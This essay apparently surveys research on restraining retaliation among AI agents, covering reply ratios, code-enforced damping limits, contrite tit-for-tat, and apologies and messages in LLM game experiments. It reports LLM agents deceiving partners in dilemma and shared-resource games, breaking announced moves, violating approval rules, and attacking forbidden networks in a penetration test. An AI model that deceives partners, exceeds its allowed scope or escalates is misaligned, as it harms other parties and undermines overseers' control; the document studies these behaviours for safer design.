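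|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 90% |
| Only the partner defected | 70% |
| Only the agent defected | 40% |
| Both defected | 20% |

A partner's defection lowers the agent's cooperation by 20 points, whatever the agent itself did last time. But if both players made the same move in almost every logged round, the drop will appear to be 70 points. Affonso calculated forgiveness from pairs of consecutive rounds without accounting for the agent's own last move, so the low forgiveness rates may partly reflect the agent's habit of repeating that move.

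For damage that varies in size, the researcher can fit an equation with a term for each influence:

damage sent today = b + g × (damage received yesterday) + k × (damage sent yesterday)

Here k measures habit, which affects stability. An agent with g = 0.4 and k = 0.7 answers one unit of damage with 0.4 the next day, then 0.28, then 0.196, and so on. The total, g/(1 − k), is the full reply ratio, which here is about 1.33. Two such agents would escalate, although each returns less than half of an attack on the first day.

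Simpler measures can miss the size of replies. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social behaviour tests, defines reciprocity as the correlation between an agent's action and its opponent's previous one. An agent that always returns double what it receives and one that always returns half would both have a perfect correlation of 1.

The ratio also depends on the scale. Under Rivera's points, answering trade restrictions (12) with a blockade (28) gives a ratio of 2.3. If the formula didn't subtract 4 from each score, the scores would be 16 and 32, and the ratio would be 2. On Payne's scale, answering a limited nuclear strike (450) with an attack on a base in the enemy's homeland (575) gives a ratio of only 1.28, although most governments would regard that as a huge step. An operator needs units in which twice the number means twice the harm, such as dollars or hours of lost work.

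Even a good scale does not show whether one nation's hostility caused another's. If a third nation's invasion alarms both A and B, each may become more hostile without reacting to the other. Rivera's ten runs contain 7,280 observations (56 directed pairs of nations over 13 overnight steps in each run), but events within a run affect one another, so the uncertainty should be based on the ten runs rather than the thousands of observations.

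Experimenters can test whether hostility causes retaliation by setting the level of hostility themselves. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) paired a language model with an opponent that defected at random at a chosen rate. The model defected more as its opponent did, but its defection rate leveled off once the opponent defected about 40 percent of the time. Early defections also made the model less forgiving for the rest of the game, so a single reply ratio would describe its behavior poorly.

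### Where to install the rule

An operator can write a damping rule in the prompt, a developer can train it into the model, or either can enforce it with ordinary code that checks each action before it happens.

A prompt is the easiest option to write and change, and Elbaum and Panter's result is the best evidence for this approach. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) reported a similar result in conversations with upset simulated users. Short instructions to avoid blame and ask for clarification reduced escalation in all nine combinations of user and model. Those users weren't attacking the agent's files, though, and calm language is easier to produce than a limited counter-attack.

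Prompts have failed in settings closer to cyber defence. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave two models the same written policy for responding to security incidents, with 200 runs for each model and condition. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.2 broke the rules slightly less often, a change comparable to a fall from 15 to 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them far more often, a change comparable to a rise from 10 to 60 percent. All the violations were of rules requiring approval before an action, the kind of rule that a ban on automated counter-attack relies on. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told models to attack only a laboratory network, but some models attacked systems that the instructions explicitly forbade.

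Training could make restraint less dependent on the exact wording. In Rivera's games without an opening incident, nuclear strikes made up 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions, while GPT-4 launched none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for restraint, because GPT-4 was also trained to follow instructions in general, and the base model was given a shorter history of the game. *DeEscalWild* (2026) tested five open-weight models before and after extra training on encounters between police and civilians. Two AI judges rated all five as better at de-escalation afterwards.

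The most relevant result comes from *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which trained a small model to decide when to hand a task to a person, the paper's meaning of "escalate". The model had to read its own chance of being right, multiply the chance of error by the penalty for a mistake, and hand over the task if the result exceeded 1, the penalty for handing it over. With an 85 percent chance of being right and a penalty of 10 for a mistake, the result is 1.5, so the model should hand over the task. After training, it made one error, in a case exactly on the boundary, and none on a kind of data it had never seen. Prompts had also helped but left more errors.

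A rule to return half the damage is no harder to calculate, so a developer could probably train a model to follow it. But when the researchers removed the information about accuracy, the model made up figures and its score fell to 84 percent. An agent that doesn't know how much damage it has suffered might also invent a number and halve it. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that training shifts a model's preferences but doesn't guarantee what it will do.

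The firmest limit is one enforced in code. The operator could keep an account for each opponent, credit it with half of any damage received, and deduct any damage the agent does in return. After a $100 attack, the agent may do $50 of damage. The code would block an $80 reply but allow a $40 one, leaving $10 in the account. Because the account starts at zero, the code would also block any unprovoked attack, and the deductions would stop the agent from using the same credit twice. Unlike a kill switch, this limit lets the agent continue its other work.

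Similar checks already exist for business rules. *NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into code that allows or blocks each action within microseconds, without calling a language model. The code relies only on the results of the agent's tools and on what users have said, never on the agent's own claims. A damping rule needs the same protection, because otherwise an agent could raise its own limit by overstating its losses.

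These checks don't have to make an agent less useful. In *SOCpilot*, enforcement by code reduced risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few small checks could increase the share of tasks completed, because they blocked mistakes that would have corrupted the records without being noticed.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) is less encouraging. Its checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 percent of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns. A blocked agent might keep requesting the same counter-attack instead of restoring its files. It might also retaliate in a way that the code doesn't count, such as ignoring a rival's messages. As with a circuit breaker, someone also has to assign a number to the damage from each kind of action in advance.

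If an agent can do real damage, its limit on retaliation should be enforced in code, because a badly worded sentence can override a limit set only by the prompt or by training. The prompt should still state the limit and suggest what to do when a reply is blocked, and training can make the agent less likely to reach the limit. The operator should also log every blocked attempt, because an agent that keeps reaching its limit is still trying to retaliate too much and will do so wherever the code has a gap.

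## Can agents repair an accident by talking?

An agent that forgives a third of all attacks is as likely to forgive a deliberate attack as an accidental one. If it could tell the two apart, it could forgive every accident and still retaliate against every deliberate attack. The simplest way to tell them apart is for an agent that attacks by accident to say so. None of the models in Payne's simulated crises ever did this, and a deliberate attacker can just as easily claim that its attack was an accident.

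### Accepting punishment

One way to repair an accident without talking is contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. A player that defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines the strategy by giving each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its opponent was not, in which case the defection counts as fair punishment. A player using the strategy defects only when its own standing is good and its opponent's is bad.

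Suppose Ann and Bob both follow this rule, and one of Ann's moves goes wrong in round 2.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Scores (Ann, Bob) | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both good |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Ann bad, Bob good |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects as punishment | 0, 5 | Both good |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both good |

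Under ordinary tit-for-tat, Ann would have copied Bob's punishment in round 4 and the feud would have continued. Here each player loses one point because of the accident. With 1 percent errors, two contrite players average about 2.98 points a round, slightly more than two players who forgive a third of defections (2.97). Contrite players also punish every unprovoked defection, so they deter attacks as well as strict tit-for-tat does, and their operators don't risk choosing the wrong forgiveness rate because there is none to set.

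Unlike generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat also spreads well among hostile players. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that began with players who always defected. Contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant took over in 79 of them when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 5.5, and in 71 when it was 3.5.

However, a contrite player can repair only its own mistakes. If Bob plays ordinary tit-for-tat and slips, Ann punishes him, he copies her punishment, and they are back in a feud. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports that generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrition restored cooperation even more effectively among players that had. Contrition's inability to repair the other player's mistakes probably explains this result. An operator that doesn't know what rule other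 companies' agents follow should therefore not rely on contrition alone.

### When both sides feel wronged

Contrition also fails when the two sides disagree about who made the mistake. Suppose both players are contrite and Bob cooperates in round 2, but Ann's monitoring software reports a defection.

| Round | Ann | Bob | What Ann believes | What Bob believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Bob attacked without cause | Nothing went wrong |
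| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | She punished Bob and he accepted it | Ann attacked without cause |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Bob attacked without cause | He punished Ann and she accepted it |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | As in round 3 | As in round 3 |

They now average 2.5 points a round, the same as two tit-for-tat players in a feud, although both follow the contrite rule perfectly. The same thing happens if an agent doesn't know that its own action went wrong, for example because its log records a successful deletion but not whose file it was. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on conflicting historical narratives, describes the same problem between people, where nobody apologises because each side thinks the other owes it an apology.

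*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a rule under which a player tracks only its own errors, so the two sides don't have to agree on anyone's standing. But the player still has to notice its errors. Messages could help, because a victim can report damage that the player doesn't know it caused.

### How people treat excuses

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such messages help people. 312 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which one move in eight was switched to its opposite. In some sessions, each player also sent a message saying which move they had chosen, and could lie.

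Messages helped only when cooperation was valuable enough. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the cooperator, messages raised intended cooperation from 33 to 44 percent. When it gave only one and a half times the cost, cooperation fell from 25 to 21 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Most excuses were false. When a player defected but claimed to have chosen to cooperate, the claim was true 24 percent of the time in the first game and 8 percent in the second. Participants seem to have judged excuses partly by the sender's record. In the first game, they forgave an excuse 52 percent of the time if the partner had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16 percent if the partner had made the same excuse in that round.

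### Messages between language models

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a similar experiment with agents built on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. Pairs of agents played 30-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each intended move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. Agents were told that either player might sometimes act unintentionally. Neutral agents had no special instructions, benevolent ones cared about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive ones could mislead the opponent if it served their interests. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

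After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent with them. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

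Messages made these agents more forgiving by this measure, but still less forgiving than a simple damping rule would have made them. A silent agent following generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a third of defections.

Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their signals to cooperate, compared with about 1 percent for neutral agents. In two-player games this mostly backfired, because opponents stopped trusting them and both sides ended up defecting. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the scores to simulate a changing population, deceivers died out if agents could exchange messages.

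Agents gained much more from deception in a game with a shared resource. In each round, four agents each chose to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the apples and cleaners got none, but the apple supply shrank if too much waste built up. At least two agents had to clean in each round to keep pace with the waste.

| One deceiver among three benevolent agents | Without messages | With messages |
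|---|---|---|
| Deceiver's average payoff per round | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent's average payoff per round | 2.14 | 1.38 |

In the games with messages, the deceptive agent promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, which left more apples for the deceiver. The honest agents could not stop cleaning without also ruining the harvest for one another, whereas a victim in a two-player game can stop cooperating with a liar without hurting anyone else. Agents that share a server or a booking system may face the same problem if a victim cannot withhold help from one agent without hurting the rest.

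The deceptive agents had explicit permission to deceive, so these results show how much damage a dishonest agent can do with messages, not how common dishonest agents are.

Some of the benefit of messages may also come from announcing a plan, which may make a small model's behaviour steadier even when there is no accident to explain. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) gave four other small models free messages in games without random errors. On average, the models changed their move between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent with them. Most of the drop came from Qwen and Granite, which switched moves almost every round when they had no messages.

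Larger models' honesty also varies from game to game. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five agents announce their moves before making them, in six games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 percent in another. GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent in one and 97 percent in another. An agent that has been honest about delivery times may therefore be much less honest about damage. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding while others did not. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

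### Free and paid apologies

An apology can include compensation as well as words. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 8,640 short games played by four models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers told two agents how the previous round had gone. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move.

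Scores in these games were penalties, so lower was better. An agent that defected against a cooperator received a penalty of 0, and its victim received 10. An apology alone did not change these penalties. In 480 of the games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the victim's penalty. For example, a transfer of 4 points would leave the apologiser with 4 and the victim with 6.

The table covers apologies by an agent that had defected against a cooperator. The free apologies come from the games where compensation was impossible.

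| Model | Apologiser cooperated after a free apology | Victim cooperated after a free apology | Apologies with compensation, when available | Apologiser cooperated after compensating | Victim cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
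| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising, whether or not they paid. Their victims were harder to convince without payment. When Gemini could compensate but only apologised, it cooperated in all 22 games, yet the victim defected in 18 of them. The victim cooperated in all eight games where Gemini paid. Payment may have made the apology believable, but Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those games may have made cooperation more likely.

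With the other two models, payment did not guarantee cooperation. Claude and its victim both cooperated in three of the 14 games with compensation, compared with nine of the 16 without it. Mistral paid every time, then defected in 40 percent of the games.

The models also differed in how well their apologies identified the agent at fault. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral often apologised when it was the victim. Some of Claude's broken promises look more like confusion than bad faith, because it sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that was defection.

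Each model was paired only with copies of itself, so the study can't show whether Gemini would accept Mistral's apology. Mixed pairs could easily do worse, because models treated announcements so differently in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The study's instructions also presented the earlier defection as the agent's own choice, so the results cover apologies for deliberate attacks and don't show whether a victim would believe that an attack had been an accident.

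### When talk can replace damping

If an agent forgives every attack that comes with an excuse, an attacker that knows this will send an excuse every time. Against such an attacker, with the usual payoffs, the agent can safely forgive no more than a third of excused attacks. Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit, so messages that carry no penalty for sending don't help the agent against this attacker.

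Talk can replace damping only if a false excuse carries a penalty or the victim can check it. Suppose a check exposes a share d of false excuses, and the victim forgives every excuse that passes and retaliates in full otherwise. A liar then escapes retaliation with probability 1 − d. This must be no more than a third, so the check has to catch at least two thirds of lies. The victim can then forgive every real accident that passes the check, instead of one in three.

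Compensation makes false excuses costly. In the earlier example of an attack that does $100 of damage and gains the attacker $60, paying for the damage leaves the attacker $40 worse off. Full retaliation would have the same effect on the attacker, but it would destroy another $100 of value and leave the victim uncompensated. Payment also makes it less important to know whether the damage was deliberate, since the attack is unprofitable either way. (Like matching, this fails if the attacker gains more than the victim loses.)

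A promise to pay doesn't bind the sender, so, like GRIT's announcements, it deserves little trust until the sender carries it out. A booking platform could require each agent to leave a deposit and pay victims from it. But compensation gives victims a reason to exaggerate their losses or leave fragile files where a careless agent will damage them. The platform would need independent evidence of the loss, and operators should limit how much an agent can pay without approval.

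A shared log could provide that evidence. If the platform recorded every command and what it changed, and neither agent could edit the record, Ann could have seen that Bob cooperated in round 2. The log is less useful for judging intent, because an accidental deletion and a deliberate one may look identical. Over time, however, it shows how often an agent has accidents. If 1 percent of an honest agent's actions go wrong, it will have five or more accidents in only about one of every 300 sets of 100 actions. An agent that claims five in 100 is probably lying or faulty, and either way its partners have good reason to stop forgiving it.

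Somebody also has to interpret the log, and may get it wrong. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, analysed a version of contrite tit-for-tat in which a player that sees an unjustified defection asks a third-party arbitrator for a ruling. The defector accepts one punishment if the arbitrator confirms the defection; otherwise the player that complained does. Cooperation then resumes even if the ruling was wrong, because both sides act on the same account of what happened.

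The arbitrator still has to be fairly accurate, or victims will do better by not complaining. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, and errors are rare. A victim that stays silent gets b − c in the next round, because both cooperate. If it complains and the arbitrator is right, which happens with probability a, it receives b and pays nothing. If the arbitrator is wrong, it pays c and receives nothing. Complaining is therefore better when

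ab − (1 − a)c > b − c, which means a > b/(b + c)

If b is three times c, the arbitrator has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. When errors are common, it has to be right about 80 percent of the time, mainly to deter deliberate defectors. A small fee for each ruling makes little difference, but a fee of half of c raises the required accuracy to nearly 90 percent. A platform's software could probably be accurate enough in determining who deleted a file, but it might not be in determining why.

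A model's internal activity might eventually help distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity as it chose its moves. Among deceptive agents' promises to cooperate, the classifier perfectly separated planned lies from cases where the agent had meant to cooperate but a random flip reversed its move. The agents' written reasoning did not reveal the difference. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises were such accidents, and a victim normally can't inspect a rival's model. A company that hosts both agents could run the check once researchers have shown that it works on other models and on agents that try to evade it.

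### Testing talk against forgiveness

A direct test would compare an agent that forgives a third of attacks at random with one that decides whether to forgive based on the attacker's excuse. Both would face honest partners that sometimes cause damage by accident, and exploiters that attack on purpose and send the same excuses. The researchers would randomly assign whether an excuse came alone, with compensation or with access to a shared log, to find out whether the compensation or the log changed the victim's response. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not establish this because their agents chose their own apologies. The agents should also come from different developers.

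Listening to excuses would be the better rule if the agent forgave more than a third of real accidents and less than a third of disguised attacks. About 65 excuses for accidents and 65 for attacks would usually be enough to distinguish a forgiveness rate of 50 percent from one of a third. If the agent met both conditions with free messages alone, operators could drop random forgiveness for partners that can communicate. If it also needed compensation or a log, they would have to keep some random forgiveness on platforms that offer neither.
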